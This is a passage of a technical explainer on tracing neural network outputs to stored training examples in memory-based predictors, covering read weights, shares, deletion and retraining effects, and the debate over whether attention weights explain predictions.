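# Tracing a neural network's output to the stored training examples it uses

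## What does a memory-based predictor store, and how does it use it?

A memory-based predictor keeps its training examples after training ends. For each new input, it finds the closest stored examples and computes its output partly from them. By contrast, a neural network usually learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its developers can delete the examples after training because what it learned from them is blended together in the weights. Engineers have built memory-based predictors to classify images, answer questions, predict the next word of a text and, with the most success recently, predict one column of a table from the others.

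Training-data attribution scores training examples by their importance to an output, for example to show that a model flagged a scan because of four earlier scans. For most networks, computing these scores takes a good deal of estimation. A memory-based predictor already computes a number for each stored example on the way to its output. What that number means, and so whether it can serve as an attribution score, depends on how the rest of the model uses it.

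The simplest memory-based predictor, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), contains no neural network. In the basic form described in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2024), kNN measures the distance from the new input to every training example, takes the K closest, and predicts their most common class, or the average of their values if the target is a quantity. The prediction therefore depends heavily on how distance is measured, and distance between raw pixels or raw columns is often a poor guide to which cases belong together.

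### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a trained network's memory holds labelled examples. Each example is a stored entry, and a new input is a query.

The query first passes through the encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) so that the model can compare inputs by distance. The encoder is the main advance over plain kNN. Training adjusts it so that inputs that should get the same answer tend to have nearby vectors, even when the raw inputs look very different. The stored entries pass through the same encoder, or occasionally through a second one trained alongside it.

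Each stored entry has a key, which is the vector that the model matches against the query, and a value, which is the content that the model reads out when the match is good. *Memory-based Parameter Adaptation* (Sprechmann, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2018) uses the most direct arrangement, in which the key is the encoder's output for the example and the value is the correct label, or the correct number if the task is to predict a quantity. In other systems the value is also a vector.

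Next the model turns distances into scores. Sprechmann and colleagues score entry $i$ by $1/(\epsilon + \|q-k_i\|^2)$, where $q$ is the encoded query, $k_i$ the entry's key and $\epsilon$ a small constant. Many other systems use an exponential function of distance or similarity. Either way the result is a raw weight $s_i$, which is larger for closer entries. Dividing it by the total gives the read weight $w_i$, and the read weights then combine the values $v_i$ into a single result $r$:

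$$w_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad r = \sum_i w_i v_i .$$

When the score is exponential, the division is called softmax. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) give essentially this pair of formulas as the general form of a read from memory. They note that it amounts to kernel smoothing, an old statistical technique for estimating a value at one point from nearby observations.

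Since the read weights add up to one, each weight depends on every entry in memory. An entry that only faintly resembles the query still gets a weight near one if all the other entries resemble the query much less. A high read weight is therefore weak evidence that the model has found a good match.

Checking every entry is slow when the memory is large, so Rae and colleagues use an index to find the K largest read weights, typically four or eight, and keep only those. With a million items in memory, this cut the time for one training pass from 12 seconds to 7 milliseconds. Every entry outside the K nearest has a read weight of exactly zero for that query, but if one of the K were removed, the next-nearest entry would take its place.

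Finally, a set of layers called the head turns $r$, which the model read from memory, into the output. Some models need no head because each value is a label, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest, so $r$ is already a list of class probabilities. Others have a head with several layers, and usually feed it the encoded query again alongside $r$.

### From nearest neighbours to memory networks

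*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) traces the use of stored examples to some of the very early work on neural networks, by Steinbuch and Piske and by Taylor, in which a memory found the nearest stored vectors and a second model was then fitted to them. In 2004, Goldberger and colleagues introduced Neighbourhood Components Analysis (NCA), which learns the distance used to compare examples. It fits a linear projection of the data so that, for each training example, other examples of the same class receive as much of the normalised weight as possible.

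Two lines of work from 2014 brought memory into deep learning. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) gave a network an external store that it could read from and write to. The network finds locations in the store partly by content-based addressing, in which it outputs a vector and gives more weight to locations whose contents resemble it. The other line of work was the Memory Networks of Weston and colleagues. The simplest version, described in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), writes each incoming item into an empty slot. Given a question, it retrieves the highest-scoring slot, then a second slot scored against the question and the first slot together. A final module words the answer.

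Error signals cannot flow back through an all-or-nothing choice of the single best slot, so training needed extra labels to mark which stored sentences supported each answer. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced this choice with a softmax, so that the network could learn which slots to use from questions and answers alone. Their network was less accurate, with a mean error of 12.6% on twenty toy question-answering tasks with 1,000 training problems each, against 6.7% for the version trained with marked sentences.

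*Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015) filled a memory with facts from the database Freebase, trained a network to query it, and then added facts from a second source, Reverb, without retraining. This matters for attribution because a fact added after training can affect an answer only through the memory, while an example present during training has also shaped the weights.

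### Four routes from memory to output

Later systems differ most in what happens to the stored entries between the read and the final answer. Four designs cover most of them.

In the most transparent design the output is a weighted vote over stored labels. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, compute it as

$$\hat y = \sum_i a(\hat x, x_i)\, y_i ,$$

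where $\hat x$ is the query, $y_i$ is the label of stored example $x_i$, and $a$ is a softmax over cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way. The formula includes kNN as a special case: set $a$ to zero for the farthest entries and to the same constant for the rest. Their memory holds a handful of labelled examples from classes that were absent from training. With 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters to choose from and one drawing of each in memory, the model was right 93.8% of the time.

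In one variant of this design, the encoders process each entry in the context of the whole memory, so removing one entry shifts the keys of all the others. Using the whole memory added around two percentage points on a set of small photographs but did not seem to help on the handwritten characters.

*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2018) puts the same kind of vote at the end of ordinary deep classifiers. Ye and colleagues applied it to tabular data with ModernNCA, which replaces the linear projection of the 2004 NCA with a deep encoder and takes the vote over the whole training set at prediction time. To limit computation, each training step compares examples with only a random subset of the others. Across 300 datasets, ModernNCA performed about as well as CatBoost, a leading method that combines many decision trees. In *TabArena* (2025), a later benchmark for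 tabular models, it ranked behind RealMLP, a network without a memory, with a rating of 1435 against 1569 on a chess-style scale when both were tuned and ensembled.

A second design reads vectors from memory and sends them through more layers. In the single-read version of End-to-End Memory Networks, the query becomes a vector $u$, and each stored sentence becomes a key $m_i$ and a value $c_i$. The read weights $p_i$ are a softmax over the inner products of $u$ with the keys. The rest is

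$$o = \sum_i p_i c_i, \qquad \hat a = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(o+u)\big),$$

where $W$ is a final matrix of weights and $\hat a$ the predicted answer. The value $c_i$ is no longer a label that a person can read. Its effect on the answer depends on $W$, and on the query vector that joins it in the sum. The model can also read several times, adding each result to $u$ before the next read. On questions that need two supporting facts, the error fell from 62.0% with one read to 15.6% with two and 14.0% with three. Each stored sentence then has three read weights for one answer, and no obvious rule says how to merge them.

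Those memories held the sentences of a short story. For stored training examples, the standard recent case is TabR, which Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2023), in *TabR*, describe as a feed-forward network with a component resembling nearest neighbours in the middle. It encodes the query and all training rows, takes the 96 nearest rows, weights them by a softmax over negative squared distance, and adds the weighted sum to the query's own vector. Further layers make the prediction. The value of a row is

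$$W_Y(y_i) + T(k-k_i),$$

a vector for the row's label plus a correction that a small network $T$ computes from the difference between the two keys. So what a row supplies changes from query to query, even though the row itself stays the same.

TabR's development also shows that the stored labels helped little until the measure of similarity improved. On a regression dataset of 20,640 rows, a plain network had an error of 0.499, and adding standard attention over the stored rows and their labels reduced it only to 0.489. The error fell to 0.418 when Gorishniy and colleagues used a single shared encoding for the query and the stored rows and compared them by Euclidean distance. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025) tests both TabR and ModernNCA on soil mapping. *Memory Wrap* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021) earlier introduced a comparable design for images, with a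 small multi-layer head.

The third design runs an ordinary predictor and a memory-based one side by side and mixes their outputs:

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{memory}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{network}} .$$

The best-known example is the kNN-LM from *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019), which mixes a language model's next-word prediction with one from a nearest-neighbour lookup in stored text. The lookup supplies a fraction $\lambda$ of the final prediction, which limits how much the stored entries can contribute directly. The rest comes from the language model's weights and can't be explained by listing neighbours.

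The fourth design places examples in the network's input, next to the query, and the network's trained weights determine how it uses them. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) does this for tables. It takes up to a million labelled rows together with the rows to predict, compresses each row into a vector, and passes the vectors through a transformer, a stack of attention layers in which training rows draw on one another and rows to predict draw on the training rows. Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* presents a competing model that works on the same principle, with the whole dataset as a single prompt. These models are now the strongest predictors on standard tabular benchmarks. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), released in September, ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena. Medical researchers also use this kind of model. In *A Surface-based Multimodal Framework for Multitask Analysis in Alzheimer's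 Disease* (2026), the model conditions each patient's prediction on the training patients' data.

TabPFN-3 combines these designs. Its classifier ends in a soft nearest-neighbour vote, in which the final vectors of the training rows serve as keys and their labels as values, and the model averages several parallel sets of read weights. Those weights can be printed, but they show only how much each row counts in the last step, not the full basis of the prediction. By then, each key has passed through many layers in which it absorbed information from other rows. Row 17, for example, may also have affected the result through its neighbours' keys, and its weight in the vote doesn't include that effect.

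Language models can use a looser version of the fourth design. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) stores solved problems with their answers and checked reasoning, retrieves some of them for each new problem, and inserts selected content into the model's input. The inserted words pass through every layer along with the question, so the model doesn't assign a single read weight to each example.

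Some systems fall outside all four. Sprechmann and colleagues use the nearest entries to train the head for a few steps, predict with the adjusted head, and then discard the adjustment. They also show that an ordinary weighted read is a special case of this procedure.

### What it means to rely on an example

"The output relies on this example" can mean at least three things. To distinguish them, let $F(M,\theta)$ be the model's output for a fixed query, where $M$ is the memory and $\theta$ the network's weights. Let $e$ be one entry, $M\setminus e$ the memory without $e$, and $\theta_{-e}$ the weights that training would have produced without $e$.

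| Meaning | Definition |
|---|---|
| Share | the term $c_e$, if $F(M,\theta)$ is a sum $\sum_i c_i$ with one term per entry |
| Deletion effect | $F(M,\theta) - F(M\setminus e,\theta)$ |
| Retraining effect | $F(M,\theta) - F(M\setminus e,\theta_{-e})$ |

The share describes the computation that took place, not a hypothetical one. It suits a user who is checking one decision, such as a doctor who wants to know which past patients went into a risk estimate and how much each one counted. If a patient with a large share has an obviously wrong recorded diagnosis, the doctor has reason to distrust the estimate.

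The deletion effect compares the model's actual output with the output it would give after a change to its memory. Data owners need this comparison when considering whether to withdraw a record, as do users of an assistant that stores facts about them. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) observes that these users depend on the system's account of a memory to decide whether to delete, correct or keep it, and that current systems show what they store but not what each item does.

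An example can take part in a computation even when deleting it would barely change the output. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) describes a model that receives both a retrieved worked example and a general rule. It shows three cases in which this memory corrected a wrong answer, so that readers can audit where the correction came from. In all three cases, either the rule or the example was enough to produce the right answer, so deleting only one of them would have left the answer correct. A reader who saw only the worked example could easily conclude that the answer depended on it.

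The retraining effect is how the output would change if the model had been trained without the example. Developers want to know it when they look for mislabelled data or decide what to include in a training set. quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?* lists debugging and dataset selection among the uses of attribution, along with machine unlearning, which removes an example's influence from a finished model. Measuring the effect exactly requires retraining without the example, so developers mostly rely on estimates, of which influence functions are the best known. Data owners may also need the retraining effect if they want every trace of a record removed, because the deletion effect is measured without changing the weights that the record helped train.

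How much the deletion and retraining effects differ depends on the system. TabPFN-3 was trained entirely on synthetic tables, so if a hospital supplies its own rows as input, those rows are only in the memory and the two effects are the same for them. TabR retrieves from the same rows it was trained on, so the two effects can differ in size and, in principle, in sign.

### A memory with five entries

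A small example shows the differences. A memory has five entries, e1 to e5, in order of distance from the query, and the task has two possible labels, A and B. The encoder has already run, and a scoring function has turned each distance into a raw weight.

| Entry | Label | Raw weight |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | A | 0.80 |
| e2 | A | 0.60 |
| e3 | B | 0.40 |
| e4 | B | 0.15 |
| e5 | A | 0.05 |

In the simplest version, the values are the labels, there is no head, and the output is the probability of A. The raw weights do not add up to one, so the model divides each by their total before it reads the memory. Each raw weight depends only on the distance between its entry and the query, so removing another entry does not change it.

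## When does an entry's weight equal its share of the output?

The five raw weights add up to 2.00, so the model halves each one to get the read weights. Since the output is a weighted vote, each read weight is also its entry's share of the vote.

| Entry | Label | Read weight | Part of P(A) | Part of P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | A | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| e2 | A | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| e3 | B | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
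| e4 | B | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |
| e5 | A | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.000 | 0.725 | 0.275 |

The model gives A a probability of 0.725, and e1's share of 0.40 is a little more than half of that.

Entry e3 has a share of 0.20, all of it in the probability of B. It adds nothing to the probability of A, but it lowers that probability because the model divides the other entries' raw weights by a total that includes e3's. Unlike the share, the deletion effect includes this reduction.

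### The exact case

This kind of vote is older than deep learning. Nadaraya and Watson separately published it in 1964 as a method of regression, and it now goes by the name of Nadaraya-Watson kernel regression. Card and colleagues give the derivation. The aim is to estimate the average value of $y$ among cases with input $x$:

$$m(x) = \frac{\int y\, p(x,y)\, dy}{\int p(x,y)\, dy}.$$

Nobody knows the density $p$, which describes how common each combination of $x$ and $y$ is. The method estimates it by centring a small smooth bump on every training example and averaging the bumps. Each bump is a product of two parts: a kernel $K(x,x_i)$, which shrinks as $x$ moves away from $x_i$, and a curve in the $y$ direction with an area of one and a mean of $y_i$. Integrating over $y$ therefore leaves $K(x,x_i)\,y_i$ in the numerator and $K(x,x_i)$ in the denominator:

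$$\hat m(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j K(x,x_j)} = \sum_i w_i\, y_i .$$

The kernel is the raw weight and $w_i$ is the read weight. With labels coded as 1 and 0, the sum is a class probability.

If the target is a quantity, the share is $w_i y_i$, which depends on where the scale has its zero. For example, a stored day with a temperature of 0°C and a read weight of 0.5 contributes nothing to a forecast in Celsius but 16 degrees to the same forecast in Fahrenheit. The read weight is 0.5 on both scales, so it is better to report the weight and the stored value separately than to multiply them.

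The split is exact under two conditions. The output must be linear in the stored values, so that it separates into one term per entry. Nothing may reach the output except through the memory, so that these terms add up to the whole output. The query can therefore affect the output only by changing the read weights, not by adding a term of its own.

Small changes to the example break these conditions. Suppose a head sharpens the vote by converting the result $r = 0.725$ to $\sigma(10(r-0.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The output is now 0.905, and it is no longer a sum of one term per entry. Removing e1's 0.40 from the full sum lowers the output by 0.757, while adding the same 0.40 to an empty sum raises it by only 0.262. Either number could arguably be called e1's contribution, although neither equals 0.40.

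Now suppose the head also receives the encoded query, and for this query the direct path adds 3 inside the logistic function. The output rises to 0.995. Swapping every label in the memory, so that e1 stood for B, would lower the output to 0.679, and the model would still predict A. The read weights would be the same as before, with e1 highest at 0.40, and would not show how much of the prediction came from the direct path.

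### A deep classifier with exact shares

A deep classifier can meet both conditions. Most such classifiers end in a softmax layer, which converts the network's last vector directly into class probabilities. Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers, which Card and colleagues built to make predictions easier to inspect, leave the rest of the network as it is and put a Nadaraya-Watson vote in place of that layer:

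$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i=k]\; s(h,h_i)}{\sum_j s(h,h_j)}, \qquad s(h,h_i) = e^{-\|h-h_i\|^2}.$$

Here $h$ is the encoded query, $h_i$ is the encoding of training example $i$, and $\mathbb{1}[y_i=k]$ is 1 if that example has label $k$ and 0 otherwise. Classical kernel regression requires choosing a kernel width. Card and colleagues fix the width, and the encoder learns to suit it during training by spreading its vectors out or pulling them together. These vectors also have fewer dimensions than the inputs, which avoids the data sparsity that hampers kernel regression on high-dimensional inputs.

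Training can't use the full sum, because every update to the encoder moves all the stored vectors. Card and colleagues instead shuffle the data into small batches and predict each example from the labels of the others in its batch $\mathcal{B}$:

$$\hat P(y_j=k \mid x_j) = \frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B},\, i\neq j} \mathbb{1}[y_i=k]\; s(h_j,h_i)}{\sum_{l\in\mathcal{B},\, l\neq j} s(h_j,h_l)} .$$

Training must leave the example itself out of the sum, because its distance to itself is zero and the model would copy its label. Training minimises the usual log loss on these probabilities. Each pass through the data took about 50% longer than for a softmax model of the same size. After training, the model encodes the whole training set, stores the vectors, and uses all of them for every prediction.

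Card and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on nine datasets of tables, images and text. They also counted how often the nearest $k$ entries alone would have given the same label as the full vote.

| Dataset | Softmax accuracy | Vote accuracy | Same label, k=1 | k=10 | k=100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Covertype | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
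| Lending Club | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Subjectivity | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| IMDB | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Amazon | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The vote was slightly less accurate on every dataset, but on eight of the nine the gap was 0.003 or less, about the size of the variation between training runs. Only Covertype showed a clear loss. Exact shares therefore reduced accuracy very little here, though the networks were fairly small and Card and colleagues weren't trying to set accuracy records.

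The agreement columns matter because tens of thousands of shares are too many to read. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the nearest entry's label matched the full model's 95% of the time. On Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest from map data, the labels matched 76% of the time, and using the nearest hundred entries raised this only to 83%. Covertype has 581,000 rows, so the nearest hundred probably hold a small part of the total weight wherever several forest types are mixed.

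Even 95% agreement on the label does not establish the size of the share. In one Fashion MNIST prediction that Card and colleagues show, the four nearest images have roughly equal weights and the same label. If thousands of other images are nearly as close, each of the four accounts for a tiny fraction of the vote, and the model would have given the same answer without any of them. Card and colleagues accept that a short list won't reproduce the probability well, and recommend it only as an approximate explanation of the label.

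You can also find how many entries settle the label for certain by going down the list in order of weight and stopping when the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than all the remaining weight. The remaining labels then can't change the result. In the five-entry memory, A has 0.40 after e1 with 0.60 still to come, so B could still win. After e2, A has 0.70 and only 0.30 remains, so two entries are enough. Card and colleagues report that most of their test cases needed "a substantial proportion" of the nearest training examples to reach this point. So even a model built to give explanations that are both exact and short enough to read usually couldn't give one.

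Unlike the shares, the raw weights also show whether anything in memory is near the query. Card and colleagues therefore add up the raw weights for each class and compare the total with the totals that held-out examples get for their true labels. A prediction gets a low credibility score if very few held-out examples have a total that low. To test this, they trained on six of Covertype's seven forest types and tested on the seventh. The mean credibility of predictions on the seventh type was 0.2 using the raw weights, compared with 0.9 for a softmax model scored in the same way from its class probabilities.

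### A model that breaks both conditions

Memory Wrap, the image classifier from La Rosa and colleagues, satisfies neither condition but improves accuracy when training images are scarce. Trained on 1,000 images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, an ordinary MobileNet-v2 network classified 42.7% of test images correctly, and the same network with Memory Wrap classified 66.9% correctly.

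For each batch of inputs, the model takes 100 training images at random as its memory and encodes them with the same encoder as the query. It then computes the cosine similarity $s_j$ between the query and each memory image, and turns the similarities into read weights with a function called sparsemax:

$$w_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\, 0),$$

where the threshold $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to one. If the similarities were 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, the threshold would be 0.267 and the weights 0.533, 0.333, 0.133, 0 and 0. Softmax would have given all five images some weight.

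The values that the model reads are the image encodings $m_j$, and the stored labels play no part in the prediction. The weighted sum of encodings goes into the head along with the encoded query $e$:

$$o = g\Big(e,\ \sum_j w_j\, m_j\Big).$$

The head $g$ is a small network with one hidden layer, so its output isn't linear in the values. The head also receives $e$ directly, and $e$ alone contains everything an ordinary image classifier would use.

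An image with a weight of zero had no influence on the output for this query and this memory, because it adds nothing to the sum and doesn't affect the threshold. Among the images with positive weight, though, a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect. The hidden layer can amplify a feature that the third image has and suppress one that the first image has, and it can be nearly insensitive to the whole sum.

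La Rosa and colleagues tested the ranking with a measure they call explanation accuracy. They ran the memory image with the highest weight through the model as the query, with a new memory, and checked whether the model predicted the same class as for the original query. With MobileNet-v2 and 5,000 SVHN training images, the classes matched 94.56% of the time. La Rosa's later thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), adds two controls. In its runs, the classes matched 94.47% of the time for the top image, 69.94% for the image with the lowest positive weight, and 11.71% for a random image from the memory, which is about what chance would give with ten digits.

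The controls show that the weights closely follow class similarity, but not that the head used the image. Suppose a head gave no weight to the memory sum and classified from $e$ alone. If it classified well, its encoder would still place pictures of the same digit near one another, so the nearest memory image would still usually belong to the predicted class. The explanation accuracy could easily be above 90% even if the image's true contribution were zero.

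La Rosa and colleagues also ran a version called Only Memory, which has no direct path and so has to predict from the memory sum. Its explanation accuracy in the same setting was 93.79%, slightly below the full model's. They take the similar figures as evidence that the memory heavily influences the full model too. But if the measure can't detect whether a model uses its memory, the figures would be close whatever the full model did with its memory.

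When the model put the top-weighted image in a different class from the query, it was right only 49.02% of the time, against 88.68% over all test images. These cases made up roughly one in ten images. The thesis reports an even lower accuracy of 39.79% for such cases, which were 7.56% of its images, and 97.84% when no image with positive weight belonged to another predicted class. A user could well treat a disagreement between the query's predicted class and the top-weighted image's as a warning. But it would be a good warning even if the head never used the memory, because a query close to images of another class is hard for any classifier. The weights also can't show whether the other entries or the direct path outweighed the top-weighted entry in these cases.

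Drawing the memory at random also makes the explanation unstable. With 5,000 training images, two independent draws of 100 have two images in common on average, so a user who runs the same query twice will see almost entirely different examples. Both sets can be accurate lists of what was in the sum, but neither supports a claim such as "the model relies on this training image", because on most runs the image isn't in the memory. La Rosa and colleagues average their test results over five draws to limit the instability, and they note that a memory chosen once in advance would also make prediction faster. The explanation would then be repeatable, but it would still depend on which 100 images someone chose.

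### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers in language processing had already argued over the same problem with attention. Attention uses a softmax to assign a weight to each word of a text, then averages the words' vectors using those weights, just as a memory model averages its stored values. Papers often coloured the words by weight and presented the highest-weighted ones as the reason for the prediction.

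Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights can be read this way. They wanted explanations to be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model's computation depended on. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

The other measures in the comparison were gradients, which track how the output responds to a slight change in a word, and leave-one-out, which removes the word. Agreement was weak with a recurrent encoder, which reads the text in both directions so that each word's vector also carries information about its neighbours. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and its averages against gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across seven text-classification datasets. With a simple encoder that handles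 each word separately, the averages ranged from 0.65 to 0.81.

Jain and Wallace then kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that put most of it on "was" and left the output at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find weights almost as different from the originals as their measure allowed, with practically no change in the prediction. They argued that when two sets of weights give the same output, it is misleading to show a user one of them as the reason. But in some cases, such as hospital notes that the model classified as diabetic, a few words largely determine the output, and moving attention away from them did change it.

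Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no actual model had produced the swapped weights. A trained component computes the weights, and the rest of the network learned alongside it, so replacing them by hand, separately for every text, breaks the link that made them worth examining. They also rejected the demand for uniqueness, arguing that attention provides *an* explanation and that the existence of another doesn't make it false. They did find the evidence on correlations convincing.

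Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights and retrains the model. On two news datasets this made almost no difference (on one, the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.964 to 0.960). They concluded that such data can't settle the argument, because the model didn't need attention there. Another test trains a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention weights as far away as possible. They were able to train such models, though the weights moved less far than in Jain and Wallace's search. They then gave the different sets of weights to a simpler network that handles each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second model's adversarial weights, so the original weights held information about which words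 matter. On one of the four datasets, about anaemia, the adversarial weights did just as well as the original ones.

The two sides ended up closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one. They say their own results should concern anyone who wants attention to provide the one true explanation of a prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not ground truth, that irrelevant words may have lowered their correlations, and that a trained attention component might never produce the weights they found.

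In the memory model's five-entry vote, the original read weights fail the uniqueness test even though they are exactly the shares. Weights of 0, 0, 0.275, 0 and 0.725 would also give A a probability of 0.725, with e5 weighted most heavily instead of e1. The test checks whether other weights could have produced the same output, while the shares describe the weights that were actually used. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore have the better argument when a user wants to know what went into the sum. Finding out whether e1 was needed requires looking beyond the weights, as Jain and Wallace argue.

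The correlation results are more useful, because they show where weights and shares come apart. In Jain and Wallace's classifiers the final score, before the output function, is

$$\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention on word $t$, $h_t$ is the word's vector and $\theta$ holds the output weights. The score does break up into exact terms, but each term is the attention multiplied by $\theta\cdot h_t$, which may be large, small or negative. And with a recurrent encoder $h_t$ isn't purely about word $t$, which Jain and Wallace suspect is the main source of the trouble.

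Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers avoid both problems because they use a label of 0 or 1 in place of $\theta\cdot h_t$ and encode each stored example separately. Memory Wrap also encodes its images separately, so it avoids the mixing but still has the problem with the head. The mixing does occur in TabPFN-3 and in the version of Matching Networks that encodes each entry in the context of the whole memory.

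The general debate remains unresolved. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would choose attention when other methods, such as gradients, are designed to produce them. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, calls the debate "unlikely to be resolved soon".

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (January 2026) adds to the doubts. It examined language models that had been told not to use a particular word and sometimes used it anyway. In the cases where failures were most common, the word's mention in the instruction got an average of 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, so attention to the instruction didn't distinguish the two outcomes. The paper interprets this to mean that attention weights show how a model routes information but don't directly show whether it uses that information.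 It studied words in a prompt, not stored training examples, but the same doubt applies to a read weight that feeds a nonlinear head.

### Ways to repair the weights

Jain and Wallace thought sparse attention was promising, because a model that selects only a few inputs must base its output on those inputs. Memory Wrap's direct path removes that guarantee, so sparsemax can rule out some images, but the model may not have used the ones it kept. The remaining fixes all deal with what happens after the model reads from memory.

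The simplest is to make the head linear. With matrices $U$ and $V$ and a constant vector $b$, Memory Wrap's output would be

$$o = \sum_j w_j\, U m_j + (Ve + b).$$

Each image now contributes an exact share, $w_j U m_j$, to the score of every class, and the bracket holds the direct path's contribution. A user could see whether the memory or the query accounted for most of a score, and might find that an image with a high weight counted against the predicted class. End-To-End Memory Networks with a single read already have this form. The shares add up only for the scores before the final softmax, because probabilities aren't linear in the scores.

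La Rosa and colleagues considered a linear head for this reason. In preliminary tests it needed lower learning rates than the standard training recipe, so they used a hidden layer to keep the comparison with ordinary networks fair. They expected a linear head could do as well or better with suitable tuning.

Removing the direct path, as in Only Memory, guarantees that everything in the output comes through the memory. The effect on accuracy varies a great deal. On SVHN with 5,000 training images, MobileNet-v2 reached 88.77% without the path and 88.68% with it. With 1,000 images and a DenseNet encoder, accuracy was 40.94% without the path and 73.69% with it. The thesis found that two further networks without the path did worse than their ordinary versions on object photographs. It suggests that this is because pictures of the same kind of object can look very different, so the memory often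 returns images of the wrong class and the direct path lets the model recover. Even without the direct path, the output can't be split exactly among the entries as long as the hidden layer stays.

Gradients work on a finished model and need no change to its design. Write $v = \sum_j w_j m_j$ for the memory sum. A method called Integrated Gradients averages the head's gradient $\nabla_v g$ along a straight line from an empty sum to the actual one, which gives each entry the score

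$$c_j = w_j\, m_j \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_v\, g(e,\, t v)\, dt .$$

The scores add up to $g(e,v) - g(e,0)$, the difference that the memory sum made to the output. If the head is insensitive to the memory, the scores are all close to zero, even when the read weights are high. Explanation accuracy does not detect this case.

The method's weakness is that its scores depend on where the line starts. For the five-entry vote with the sharpening head and no direct path, starting from zero gives e1 a score of 0.495 and e3 a score of 0. Zero here stands for a memory in which every label is B. Starting from an evenly split memory instead gives e1 0.360 and e3 −0.180. Each set of scores is correct for its starting point. La Rosa and colleagues had this problem when they used the method to highlight pixels in the query and in the memory images. They started from a white image, so the method could not highlight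 white digits, and they note that another choice would have given different highlights.

Memory tracking is for networks that write their own memory. La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2020), in *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, developed it for differentiable neural computers, in which a recurrent network reads an input step by step and saves its internal states in an external memory. The slots hold pieces of the current input, not training examples, so a slot's read weight can't be interpreted without knowing what the network wrote there. The method therefore records the input step at which the network wrote to each slot, and which slots have the highest read weights when it answers. Combining the two records links the answer to parts of the input. To keep this link clear, the researchers also stopped the network from overwriting used slots.

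One test used four-sentence stories, for which the network chooses between two endings. The method ranks the sentences by how often their slots are among the ten most read at each step. Given only the top-ranked sentence, the network made the same choice as with the full story 63.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a random sentence and 53.6% for the lowest-ranked one. Guessing would give about 50%. This is stronger evidence than Memory Wrap's class agreement because it tests whether the selected material is enough to produce the output, but the advantage over a random sentence is only about eight percentage points. In an untrained network, the top and bottom sentences gave nearly the same result (56.0% and 55.4%), so the ranking depends on what the network has learned.

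Differentiable neural computers also have a direct path, because they add the recurrent network's own output to what it reads from memory. When La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi set that output to zero to check its importance, the network still chose the right ending 68.8% of the time, compared with about 72% when intact, so the memory alone was enough for most of its accuracy. This average can hide individual answers that came entirely from the direct path, and the thesis recommends using gradients to find them. Memory Wrap could be tested the same way, by blanking out the encoded query where it enters the head, leaving the read weights unchanged, and counting how many predictions stay the same.

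## How much would the output change if an entry were deleted?

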